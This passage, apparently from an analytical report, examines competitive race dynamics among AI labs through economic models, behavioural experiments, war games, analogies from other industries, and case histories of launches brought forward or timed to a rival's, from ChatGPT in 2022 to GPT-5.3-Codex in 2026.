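If α − β = 0.2 and *g* = 0.5, profits grow at 0.2 per unit of time under joint racing and 0.1 under joint pacing. Racing therefore adds 0.1 to growth but exposes the firms to the hazard. If the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold, racing and pacing are worth the same at a hazard of 0.1 per unit of time, and pacing is worth more at any higher hazard. With a hazard of 0.15 and a discount rate of 0.3, pacing is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1), or 5 times current profits, while racing is worth 1/(0.3 + 0.15 − 0.2), or 4 times.

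An equilibrium also requires that neither firm can do better by racing while the other paces. In the basic model neither can, because its rival would see the acceleration immediately and race too, exposing both firms to the hazard without giving either a lead. Pacing is therefore an equilibrium from 0.1 upwards, but racing may be one too.

To see why, consider a firm whose rival will race whatever happens. If it slows to speed *g* alone, it gives up (1 − *g*)α of its own growth, and the rival gives up nothing in return. Even a firm in the lead, which could reduce the danger by slowing, would do so only if the hazard were greater than this loss. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the loss is 0.25, and the model has three regions:

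| Hazard per unit of time | Which is an equilibrium? |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Racing only |
| 0.1 to 0.25 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 0.25 | Pacing only |

In the middle region, each firm's choice depends on what it expects of the other, as in the earlier game where a lab did best to copy its rival. If the hazard rises with distance, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard at which racing would be worth the same. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, to 0.04 and 0.1 at *g* = 0.8, because racing gains a firm less when the safe speed is already high.

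A leader may even slow down or pause while its rival catches up, because a firm that is behind will keep racing until it draws level, and joint pacing can't start before then. The leader has to either keep its lead and accept the danger, or give up its lead for a safe future.

Whether slowing down is worthwhile for the leader depends on what the rival does next. In one example, the leader starts exactly on the safety threshold, with its rival a little behind. Continuing to race is worth 0.345 times the leader's current profits. Slowing until the rival catches up is worth 0.370 if both then pace permanently, but only 0.340 if the rival keeps racing. The leader also won't wait if safety is too far behind, because the wait would be long and dangerous.

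The model makes pacing look harder than it should be because it assumes that firms count only their own lost profits. If they also cared about harm to the public, they would pace at lower hazards. But it also assumes that both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is, which makes pacing look easier. Real labs disagree about how dangerous their models are, and a lab that thinks it is still below the threshold will see no reason to slow down.

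### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

Labs do not see each other's progress immediately. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a version of its model in which a firm's progress becomes visible, and starts to affect profits and danger, only after a deployment lag of length *L*. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing can build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival notices, where *g* is the pacing speed as a fraction of full speed. The rival can then race too, but it can't close the gap because both firms are at full speed. A longer lag therefore makes cheating more profitable.

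For the parameters used above, with a constant hazard and a discount rate of 0.3, joint pacing survives only up to these lags:

| Hazard per unit of time | Longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 0.7 |
| 0.15 | 1.8 |
| 0.20 | 4.6 |
| 0.25 or more | Any lag |

At a hazard of 0.1, any lag rules out pacing. At 0.15, both firms would earn a quarter more by pacing than by racing, but pacing fails if the lag exceeds 1.8 units of time. At 0.25 or more, the lag no longer matters because a firm wants to stay on the threshold whatever its rival does. Joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

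This is a problem for a lab that holds back a finished model out of restraint. If it keeps developing at full speed, the longer lag may make rivals trust it less and give them more reason to race in secret themselves. A lab can shorten the lag without releasing anything by letting outside evaluators such as METR track its internal progress and publish what they find. That works only if the lab lets them publish the details rivals need, and Anthropic redacted much of this evidence from METR's October assessment. The race model also assumes that only deployed AI models are dangerous. If a lab's internal use of a model can cause a disaster, these figures understate the danger of a long lag.

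In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops developing can never start again. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they never go past the point where even a firm with no active rival would want to stop. If they find out slowly enough, racing until disaster is also an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm suspect that its rival will never stop. When firms have little trust that their rivals will ever stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Better monitoring usually helps, but at middling levels of trust it can at first do harm. A firm that will soon know whether its rival has stopped loses little by waiting for confirmation before stopping itself, and if both firms wait, both keep going.

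### Deploying at an expected loss

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous danger may not slow a race. Two sides are close to deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of mental work people can. The chance that it is safe is

π = 1 − *e*^(−λτ)

where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is the speed of learning. Here *e* is again the constant 2.718, not enmity. With λ = 0.1 a month, 16 months of research makes π about 0.8. Each further month helps less than the one before.

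Suppose that π is 0.8, a safe AGI is worth 25 to whoever deploys it first, deployment costs 10, and a disaster costs each side 100. The side that deploys first can expect

0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −10

The other side gets none of the prize but suffers the same disaster, so its expected payoff is −0.2 × 100, or −20. Each side would rather lead than follow, although both would do better if neither deployed, which would leave each at 0.

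The expected cost of disaster, 20, appears in both payoffs, so it doesn't affect which is larger. In this example, leading beats following whenever the prize is worth more than 10/0.8, or 12.5. But deployment is profitable on average only if the prize is worth more than 30/0.8, or 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the cost of disaster doubles to 200, the upper limit rises to 62.5 but the lower limit stays at 12.5, so the region grows and neither side becomes more willing to wait.

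The result depends on the assumption that if one side holds back, the other will deploy immediately and at the same risk. Tan defends this by saying that the race is already under way. But suppose the rival would take longer and deploy when π had reached 0.9. Following would then be worth −0.1 × 100, or −10, the same as leading. If the loss from disaster were 200 instead of 100, leading would be worth −30 and following −20, so each side would prefer to wait. The size of the disaster therefore matters again when holding back gives time for safety research, which is the main reason to hold back.

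The suicide region in the first example also disappears if the follower gets 40 percent of the prize. That is the follower's share in the earlier release race with α = 0.6, so the suicide region fits a struggle for world dominance better than a contest for software customers. Tan suggests creating such a share by treaty, with the winner promising part of its gains to the loser.

In other models too, a race does not always push everyone to deploy. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a state that is behind does not use a risky technology before catching up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms do race to build AGI even though they expect to lose by building it, but only when the market is above a critical size. Below that size, they expect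 to gain from AGI even after allowing for the danger.

### How race framing changes the choice

A lab acts on the payoffs it believes it faces, so changing those beliefs can change its choice. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, shows how much depends on these beliefs, using a model in which two sides each decide whether to build a superintelligent AI or pause. If both pause, each gets 0. A side that builds alone gets *W* if its AI is safe, but with probability *p* the AI causes a catastrophe and everyone loses *D*. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first, and only the first AI matters.

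If the rival is going to build, building is always the better choice, because the danger exists either way. If the rival is going to pause, building is better only when *p* is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold is 50 percent when a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good. It falls to 10 percent when the catastrophe is nine times as bad and to 1 percent when it is 99 times as bad.

Below the threshold, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side builds regardless of what it expects the other to do. Above the threshold, it is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to pause if it trusts the other to pause. Anyone who persuades a lab or government that the winner will rule the world, or that the danger is small, can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma without any change in the technology. Personal hopes could have the same effect. One reader of the essay pointed out that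 a leader who expects superintelligence to save them from dying of old age might value winning very highly.

According to the essay, the harm from losing does not affect the threshold. It does affect how confident a side must be that its rival will pause before it should pause too. Let *W* be 1, *D* be 9 and *p* be 20 percent. If the harm from losing to a safe rival is 1, a side should pause when it thinks its rival is at least 44 percent likely to pause. If race framing leads it to believe that the harm is 3, the required likelihood rises to 62 percent. Two sides that both fear catastrophe and would prefer to stop can therefore still fail to pause.

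Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, treat talk of a race as a separate danger from a real race. A lab that believes it is in a race may cut corners even if its rivals are not racing. Others may then see it hurrying and conclude that the race is real. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledge that the talk reflected actual changes, such as companies competing for a small pool of researchers and China announcing that it aimed to lead the world in AI.

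Some people who promote the race framing stand to gain from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. In an essay opposing safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the single greatest risk of AI. Such interests are a reason to check these claims carefully, but they don't make the claims false. Experiments can test whether the framing changes people's decisions.

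### Should a careful lab keep up?

Opponents of racing to AGI argue that it is a bad choice even for a selfish actor. The winner may not dominate anyone, since close rivals can copy its methods or reach the same point a few months later. Racing also leaves safety researchers less time and could alarm a nuclear-armed rival that expects to lose. A country or company that races gives up the chance of an agreement that might have brought it most of the benefits with much less danger.

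People at the labs usually reply that someone will build AGI anyway, so the most careful developer should be the one to do it. A lab that falls behind loses customers, money and researchers, and then has little influence over how others behave. Amodei's pacing essays make a version of this argument.

Tan shows how the same reasoning can speed up a race. In the example above, suppose a lab thinks that its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 60 percent. Its expected loss from following is now 0.4 × 100, or 40, while its expected loss from leading is still 10. The lab would rather deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing, and the more it fears a disaster, the stronger this preference becomes. If each lab thinks its own AGI is safer, at least one of them is wrong, but both will hurry.

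*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* supports part of the labs' reply. It models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for the labs as a group, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6 percent. Under a weaker rule that delays arrival by at most 12 months, the chance is 47 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario, not a forecast, but the comparison shows how much a shared rule might achieve.

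A lab that slows down alone achieves much less, and its rivals may not slow in response. When three roughly equal labs compete and one slows a little, the others slow too only if the winner's prize is more than three times what each lab would keep anyway. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. So a lab that wants a slower race probably needs some way to influence the others.

But the reply leaves out the danger a lab adds by staying in the race. In the same model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two racing labs and 75 percent with three, because each lab has more rivals to beat and counts a smaller part of the danger as its own. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly find that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. A careful lab that joins a race therefore reduces the danger only if it makes the others careful enough to outweigh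 this effect. These calculations can't show whether it would, since every lab in the model spends the same share of its computing power on safety.

Anthropic's release of Claude 3 in March 2024 made this a practical dispute. Some people who were worried about AI safety thought the release would make OpenAI hurry, and others thought it would make little difference.

Suppose OpenAI had decided to ship its next model three months sooner. The model needed to beat Claude 3, so OpenAI would have had little reason to save time on pretraining or the later training that makes a model useful. It would more likely have cut testing for dangerous abilities, or product work and user trials. Less product work would mainly have hurt OpenAI itself.

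Less safety testing would have been more worrying, though perhaps not for GPT-5 itself, which few people expected to cause a catastrophe. The fear was that short tests would become normal and that OpenAI would still be using them when a truly dangerous model arrived. A poorly tested model might also have embarrassed the company into testing the next one more thoroughly. And a lab can sometimes save time without cutting a whole stage, for example by using more chips or by testing while training continues.

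A second worry was that OpenAI would move people and computing power from safety research to making models more capable. Existing safety teams were hard to reassign because their skills and motives were different, and outsiders would probably have heard about it. New money and chips were easier to redirect, and outsiders would have been much less likely to notice. Claude 3's results might also have shown OpenAI which research to pursue, although this would have helped only where OpenAI had not already made the same advances.

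Those who thought the effect was small pointed out that Claude 3 was not far ahead of GPT-4, which was already a year old, and that Google had published strong results for Gemini Ultra first, so OpenAI would have felt some of the same pressure without Anthropic. They also credited Anthropic with leading other labs to adopt safety frameworks and test their models more. Sceptics replied that if this safety work was inadequate, copying it would only make everyone feel safer than they were.

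GPT-5 came out in August 2025, 17 months after Claude 3. That gap makes a dramatic acceleration unlikely but doesn't rule out a smaller one, since GPT-5 might otherwise have come even later, and OpenAI released several other models in between. Settling the question would require comparing OpenAI's internal schedules and testing plans from before and after Claude 3's release in March 2024.

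## Experiments, war games and evidence from other industries

Researchers can put people in a simplified version of a lab's release decision and change one thing at a time. They can't do this with real events, such as by rerunning March 2024 without Claude 3 to see whether OpenAI would have moved more slowly. They can also study decades of release dates in other industries. None of this evidence comes from AI labs making real decisions, so its value depends on how closely each setting resembles the labs' own.

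### How rivals shorten a wait

In *Preemption Games*, Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008) had 72 students play a computer investment game. The investment's value started at 50 and moved up or down by 3 percent five times a second, with a slight upward tendency. At every step, the opportunity had a small chance of vanishing. Each player had a private cost between 50 and 80 and could invest once, earning the value at that moment minus the cost.

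The students played ten rounds alone and then 25 in groups of three, where the first to invest took the whole profit. In theory, a player with a cost of 65 and no rivals should wait until the value reaches about 97 in one version of the game and 117 in the other. With two rivals, the same player should invest at 70 or slightly below in both versions.

Students invested earlier when they had rivals. The median investment came at a value of 66 or 67 in groups, compared with 80 and 87 for students playing alone. The player with the lowest cost won about 80 percent of the time, and the player with the highest cost won less than 5 percent of the time. If a low cost is like having a nearly finished model, this suggests that the most prepared lab will usually release first.

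The theory did less well on the details. It predicts that players with low costs will hold out for a larger profit than players with high costs, but in most of the data, players held out for about the same profit whatever their costs. Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2010), the published version, therefore calls the support for this prediction qualified. Players lost very little by holding out for a fixed profit margin. In simulations, the best such margin earned within a cent a round of the theoretical optimum.

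The students became hastier with experience. Their margins started at 7 or 8 points and shrank by 0.1 to 0.2 points a round. Students playing alone also invested much earlier than the theoretical optimum, so rivals were not the only cause of haste.

Like AI labs, these players did not know how ready their rivals were. But waiting was far riskier for them than it is for most labs, because a player who came second got nothing. A lab that releases second still gets customers and can release another model a few months later. The players also learned only after each round whether a rival had invested, so they could not respond to a rival's move.

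*Clock games* (Brunnermeier and Morgan, 2010) reports experiments in which each player received a private signal at a random time and then decided how long to wait before acting. Some players could see each other's moves. The paper's theory predicts that players will wait less when the signals arrive closer together, and that once one player moves, others who can see the move will follow immediately. The results broadly matched both predictions. Labs with finished models in reserve might likewise launch right after a rival, but a lab whose model is still in training cannot.

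### An experiment on safe and unsafe development

Players in these games could lose money by hurrying, but they could not cut safety. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) gave players that option in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online to play companies in a technology race and analysed 338 players' choices.

In each round, two rivals chose between Safe development, which moved them one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which every round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

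Unsafe choices could cost the winner everything it had earned in the race. The chance of this setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. For a race of nine rounds, the expected length, the rules give these average earnings:

| Maximum risk | Each player's earnings if both always choose Safe | Each player's earnings if both always choose Unsafe | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
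|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

Even at a maximum risk of 90 percent, players chose Unsafe more than half the time. The prize for a narrow win helps explain this. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, choosing Unsafe once is enough to win a nine-round race, with only a 10 percent chance of a setback. This earns 99 points on average, compared with 59 for a tie. Qi's release race rewards a tiny lead in the same way.

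Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60, and that people's general willingness to take risks would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The effects in the title come from exploratory analyses, which are more likely to turn up chance patterns. In one of these, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. The analysis that the researchers had planned in advance found a weaker link, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

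The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. A simpler analysis that ignores how previous choices change the effect of position finds no clear effect.

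Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how often people would have chosen Unsafe without one. The setback hurt only the winner, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. Sharing the danger might make players more careful, or it might make caution seem pointless if the rival is reckless. Players also knew exactly how safe their rival had been in the last round, which labs seldom know about each other.

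### When the name of the game changes the result

To test whether talk of a race itself makes people less cooperative, researchers need to change the wording but keep the payoffs the same. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) did something similar in *The Name of the Game*. American college students, and Israeli pilots and their instructors, played several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. The experimenters called it the "Community Game" for some players and the "Wall Street Game" for others.

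*Radical framing effects in the ultimatum game* reports that the American students were more than twice as likely to cooperate when the game had the Community name. People who knew the players had tried to predict who would cooperate, but their predictions didn't separate cooperators from defectors, and the name had a far larger effect than they expected.

The game's name seems to work mainly by changing what players expect of each other. *Investigating Dishonesty* describes later experiments by Ellingsen and colleagues in which the effect disappeared when players moved one after the other, or when only one player controlled her own choice. If the Community name simply made people want to cooperate, it should have worked in these cases too. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* also reports that names change players' beliefs about whether the other player will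 cooperate.

In the games described earlier in which a lab does best to copy its rival, race talk could move both labs from waiting to hurrying by changing their expectations. If labs respond as the players did, such talk should matter most when they cannot see each other's progress, such as during pretraining, and less once a rival's launch has made its choice public.

Other experiments have given different results. In *Social framing effects in leadership by example* (Cartwright and Drouvelis, 2024), one player contributed before the others. Contributions were lowest when the experimenters used the Community name and called the players "First Mover" and "Second Mover". A working-paper version, *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), reported higher average contributions under the Wall Street name, but the difference disappeared after accounting for players' beliefs. *Accounting for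 preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* found that framing had mixed effects in games where players contribute to a shared fund.

So a game's name can change how people play even when the payoffs stay the same, but the direction of the change is not fully predictable. The effect on companies could be much larger or smaller. Labs have years of experience with each other, and a wrong guess about a rival could cost them billions. Experimenters also tell both players the same name for the game, while executives hear race talk from people with something to sell and may discount it. The experiments leave out the other effect of race talk described earlier, which is to change how much a lab thinks it would gain by winning.

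### War games about transformative AI

War games offer more realistic choices than experiments but less control over conditions. *Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about building AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

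Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions and divides its research capacity without knowing what the others have chosen. It can keep these decisions secret. A facilitator works out what happens, and if a team deploys transformative AI, a dice roll helps determine whether the AI is safe.

Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. Most of the others were for existing groups, including AI companies, think tanks and university courses, and usually had 8 to 12 players. In at least ten games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance.

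When all research was public, the companies almost always raced. Teams agreed to slow down or to develop transformative AI jointly in only a few games, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity then broke the agreement. The race often had no single winner because more than one team reached transformative AI on the final turn.

In these games, no team delayed deploying transformative AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Some players paused development before reaching transformative AI, and this often prevented a catastrophe.

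The players knew about AI risk, and in almost every game at least one team championed safety. Companies spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, but companies still tended to neglect safety research until the last moment or try to get someone else to pay for it.

However, the rules may have encouraged this, because each team had conditions for winning and the game ended soon after the final deployment. A real lab has to think about its next model and about customers who might leave after an accident. Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos Preview, a choice that no team made at the end of a game. But Mythos Preview was much less powerful than the AI in the game, and Anthropic could still sell other models.

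It was also very common for teams to steal model weights or research secrets, which could erase a lead just before the end of a game. A lab that delays a release for safety reasons must therefore also protect the model from theft while it waits. Players had little time for any of this, since the designers deliberately made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality.

The findings are most useful as a list of things that can go wrong, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues give rough frequencies, not counts. The frequencies rely on the recollections of three facilitators who helped design the game and judged players' actions. Facilitators had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They also shared their experiences between games, so their accounts are not independent.

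### Why an announcement can make customers wait

A lab that isn't ready to launch can still try to influence its rival's customers by announcing its upcoming model. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) explains why this can work. In the paper's model, customers arrive over time and choose between an old technology and a new one that is not available yet. Each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it.

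If nobody knows the new technology is coming, early customers choose the old one, which makes it more attractive to everyone who comes later. An announcement persuades some early customers to wait, so the old technology gains fewer users and the new one has buyers ready when it arrives. This can decide which technology wins. It can also leave users as a whole worse off, because people who already have the old technology lose the benefit of a growing network.

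Switching costs matter even without such network effects. Suppose a customer needs an AI model for the next 12 months. The current one is worth 10 a month, and a rival promises one worth 16 a month, available in three months. Waiting for the new model brings 9 × 16, or 144, while using the current one all year brings 120. Using the current model for three months and then switching brings 174 minus the cost of switching.

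If it costs less than 30 to switch, the customer should buy now and switch later, and an early announcement gains the rival nothing. If it costs between 30 and 54, the announcement makes the customer wait, but they would have switched eventually without it. If it costs more than 54, a customer who had bought the current model would never switch, so the announcement wins the rival a sale it would otherwise have lost.

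Someone with a monthly chatbot subscription is probably in the first group. A company about to sign a long contract or build its software around one model could be in either of the others. Preannouncement is therefore likely to work better on large business customers than on the general public. Network effects are weaker for AI models than for the technologies Farrell and Saloner had in mind, but switching can still be expensive for a company whose staff are used to one model and whose software is built around it.

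The promise also has to be believable. In *Truth or Consequences*, Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) studied "vaporware", software that misses its announced release date or never appears. In their model, a firm can announce such a product to deter a competitor from entering the market. Their evidence from the software industry suggests that some firms did this intentionally, though a late product can just as easily result from bad planning.

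AI labs can make their promises more credible by showing test results or giving selected customers access. They also release models often, so buyers soon find out whether a lab keeps its word. But an early announcement can invite scrutiny before the product is ready, a risk Google took when it announced its Bard chatbot in February 2023.

### Choosing a date for a film

Film studios face a simpler version of the timing problem because they often have a finished film and can choose which weekend to release it. The most popular weekends also attract the strongest competition. Einav (2007), in *Seasonality in the U.S. Motion Picture Industry*, separated seasonal changes in demand from changes in the films on offer. He found that demand explained about two-thirds of the seasonal variation in ticket sales, and the rest came from studios releasing more and better films at busy times.

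In *Not All Rivals Look Alike* (2010), Einav modelled the choice of release date as a game between film distributors. He found that they crowded too many films into the big holiday weekends, and that spreading them out would have increased box-office revenue. This is evidence that experienced companies can choose poor dates, even when moving a release by a week or two needs no further work on the product.

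AI launches also compete for attention, so a lab might get more press coverage by avoiding the week of a rival's release. But AI has no equivalent of a holiday weekend, when demand for films rises. A lab can also improve its model or cut the price within days of launch, whereas a film stays largely the same after it opens. And people can watch two films in the same month, while a company may choose only one main AI supplier.

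If a lab releases a new model every nine to thirteen weeks, each one is current for about as long as a successful film stays in cinemas. A two-week delay then uses up a substantial part of the period when the model sells best. Delaying to avoid a crowded launch week is therefore worthwhile only if the extra attention brings customers who stay.

### Scientists who come second

The measured loss from being beaten to a discovery is moderate, although it is often described as a scientist's worst nightmare. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped!*, studied structural biology, which works out the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Scientists deposit their results in a shared database, the Protein Data Bank, and Hill and Stein used its dates to identify teams working on the same structure at the same time.

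Teams that lost these races were 2.5 percent less likely to publish and 18 percent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. Their papers received 20 percent fewer citations than the winners', or about 45 percent of the two papers' combined total. Structural biologists who answered a survey expected losing a race to do more harm than it did. AI researchers might make the same mistake about a rival's launch, and a lab that overestimates the harm of coming second will hurry more than it should.

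Even an accurate estimate can cause a lot of haste. In Qi's release race, a near-even split of 55 to 45 was enough to bring the first launch forward from 12 months to 5.2. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein found signs of this in the same field. The most promising structures drew more competition, and scientists finished them faster but did lower-quality work, as measured by standard technical scores.

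Promising structures might simply be harder to get right. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. The relationships were weaker in this group, which suggests that competition caused at least part of the drop in quality.

The comparison with AI is imperfect, and the differences have opposite effects on the pressure to release early. A lab that comes second can win customers with a better model a month later, whereas a scientist cannot improve a beaten paper and republish it as a new discovery. This should make labs less afraid of losing one race. But a lab can also fix many faults after launch, which makes releasing too early less damaging. Later fixes help little if someone has already used the model to cause serious harm, or if the lab has published the weights.

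## Launches brought forward or matched to a rival's

The students in the investment game moved early because somebody else might move first. By several accounts, OpenAI released ChatGPT for the same reason. Since then, frontier labs have launched models on the same day as a rival, the day before a rival's event, and days or weeks ahead of their own plans. Sometimes an executive or several insiders have explained the timing, but more often the dates are the only evidence.

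### ChatGPT, Bard and GPT-4o

In autumn 2022 OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 and planned to release it early the next year. In mid-November its managers told staff to release a chatbot based on an improved version of an older model within about two weeks. Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times in February 2023 that some executives feared other companies would upstage OpenAI by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 was ready. They also wanted user feedback to improve GPT-4. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel later wrote in The Atlantic that rumours inside OpenAI focused on Anthropic. OpenAI released the chatbot, ChatGPT, on November 30.

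Both accounts rely on unnamed insiders, but they come from different reporters and agree on the main point, so the evidence of OpenAI's motive is fairly good. OpenAI feared that Anthropic would launch a chatbot first. Anthropic did have a working chatbot, Claude, but had decided to hold it back. OpenAI couldn't see that, so it hurried its own launch.

Google declared a "code red" over the threat that ChatGPT's success posed to its search engine, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert*. On February 6, 2023, Google announced a chatbot called Bard. The next day Microsoft showed a new version of its Bing search engine, built on an OpenAI model. Google gave Bard only to selected testers at first, and the public could not sign up until March 21, 43 days after the announcement. So Google hurried the announcement much more than the product.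 Bard's promotional material contained a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and after Reuters pointed it out, Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

Google never said that Microsoft's event determined its date, so the evidence for a link is the timing and Google's known alarm. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance".

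On March 14, 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, Anthropic opened Claude to business customers, and Google announced AI features for its office software. Nobody has published evidence that any of the three companies moved its date, although the timing looks like a scramble. A Microsoft executive in Germany had said five days before the launch that GPT-4 would arrive the following week, so Anthropic and Google could have planned around it, but it is unclear whether either did.

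OpenAI's motive for presenting GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, is better documented. Google had announced months before that its annual developer conference would begin on May 14. In September 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives had wanted to launch before the conference and take attention from Google. A 2025 lawsuit against OpenAI also alleges that its chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch forward for this reason, though a complaint gives only one side's case. As with Bard, part of the product wasn't ready, and most paying users had to wait until September for the voice mode OpenAI had demonstrated in May.

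Willison (2026), a programmer who reviews new models on his blog, remembers OpenAI's big announcements repeatedly coinciding with releases of Google's Gemini models in 2024. In February, for example, OpenAI showed its video generator, Sora, on the same day that Google announced Gemini 1.5. Google may have been the one adjusting its dates in some of these cases, but not for its May conference, whose date it had made public long before OpenAI announced an event.

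### DeepSeek R1 and a promise to hurry

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a free model that rivalled OpenAI's best reasoning model, on January 20, 2025. A week later, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded in Apple's American store, and technology shares fell sharply. That day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 impressive on X, said it was invigorating to have a new competitor, and promised that OpenAI would "pull up some releases".

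A public promise by the chief executive is about the best evidence of motive there can be, but it is much harder to find a release that OpenAI actually brought forward. On January 17, three days before R1 appeared, Altman had said that the next model, o3-mini, was a couple of weeks away, and it came out on schedule on January 31. The research assistant that OpenAI launched two days later may have come early, but OpenAI had not published a date for it.

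In February Altman said that OpenAI would build its stronger o3 model into GPT-5 instead of releasing it separately. In April he reversed this, and o3 came out on April 16, sooner than customers would have got it under the February plan. But his explanation, that GPT-5 was harder to put together than expected, had nothing to do with DeepSeek. A promise to hurry is also easy to make, and it might persuade customers to wait even if no date changes.

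### Gemini 3 and the second "code red"

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025. OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the next day, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 within the week. Willison found OpenAI's timing "interesting". Gemini 3 Pro led on almost every test that Google published. On one that measures how well a model fixes real software bugs, it scored 76.2 percent, just behind an Anthropic model. OpenAI reported 77.9 percent for its new model, so it could claim first place on that test.

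On December 1 Altman declared a "code red" of his own. He told employees to delay plans for advertisements in ChatGPT and work on improving the models, according to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*. He also postponed work on AI agents. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told Bloomberg that the company had declared code reds before, to make staff drop lower-priority work and concentrate on one goal (*OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says*, 2025).

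Four days later The Verge reported that the code red had brought the planned release of GPT-5.2 forward from later in December to December 9, because of pressure from competitors. The report, which Awesome Capital (2025) reposted, adds that OpenAI's planned dates often shift because of development problems, shortages of server capacity, or rivals' announcements and leaks. GPT-5.2 came out on December 11.

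If OpenAI had originally planned to launch GPT-5.2 later in December, launching on December 11 saved it at most 20 days, and probably less than two weeks if it had meant to avoid the week of Christmas. 9to5Mac points out that the interval between versions had shrunk by much more than that. GPT-5.1 came out on November 12, three months after GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 followed in under a month. An extra week or two would still have left a gap of only about six weeks, so most of the acceleration must have another cause.

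OpenAI disputed part of this account. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that Fidji Simo, who runs the company's applications business, told reporters on launch day that GPT-5.2 was not a direct result of the code red. Her statement, as Kahn gives it, and The Verge's account could both be true. OpenAI could not have developed the model from scratch in ten days, so work on it must have started well before Altman's memo, but the memo could still have changed the launch date.

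Garner (2025), in *When Speed Beats Perfection*, writes that some employees reportedly wanted more time to work on GPT-5.2 but management overruled them. This account is secondhand, so it deserves less weight than The Verge's own reporting. If true, OpenAI knew it was giving up some quality for an earlier date. Garner considers GPT-5.2 a modest improvement rushed to market, although the model took or shared first place on several tests.

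### Fifteen minutes on February 5, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within half an hour. According to TechCrunch, both companies had planned to launch at 10:00 a.m. Pacific time, but Anthropic moved its release forward to 9:45.

Many later accounts get these events wrong. VentureBeat's report, as quoted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude*, says the two launches came at exactly the same time on Wednesday. The Biggish's *OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex tops benchmarks, claims it helped build itself* also gives Wednesday, but says OpenAI launched first. Oxford e-Research Centre's *MondAI Roundup* (2026) dates both releases to February 5, minutes apart, and Interconnects' *Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3, and the post-benchmark era* confirms that this was a Thursday. Such errors matter when an argument about motive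 depends on which company launched first.

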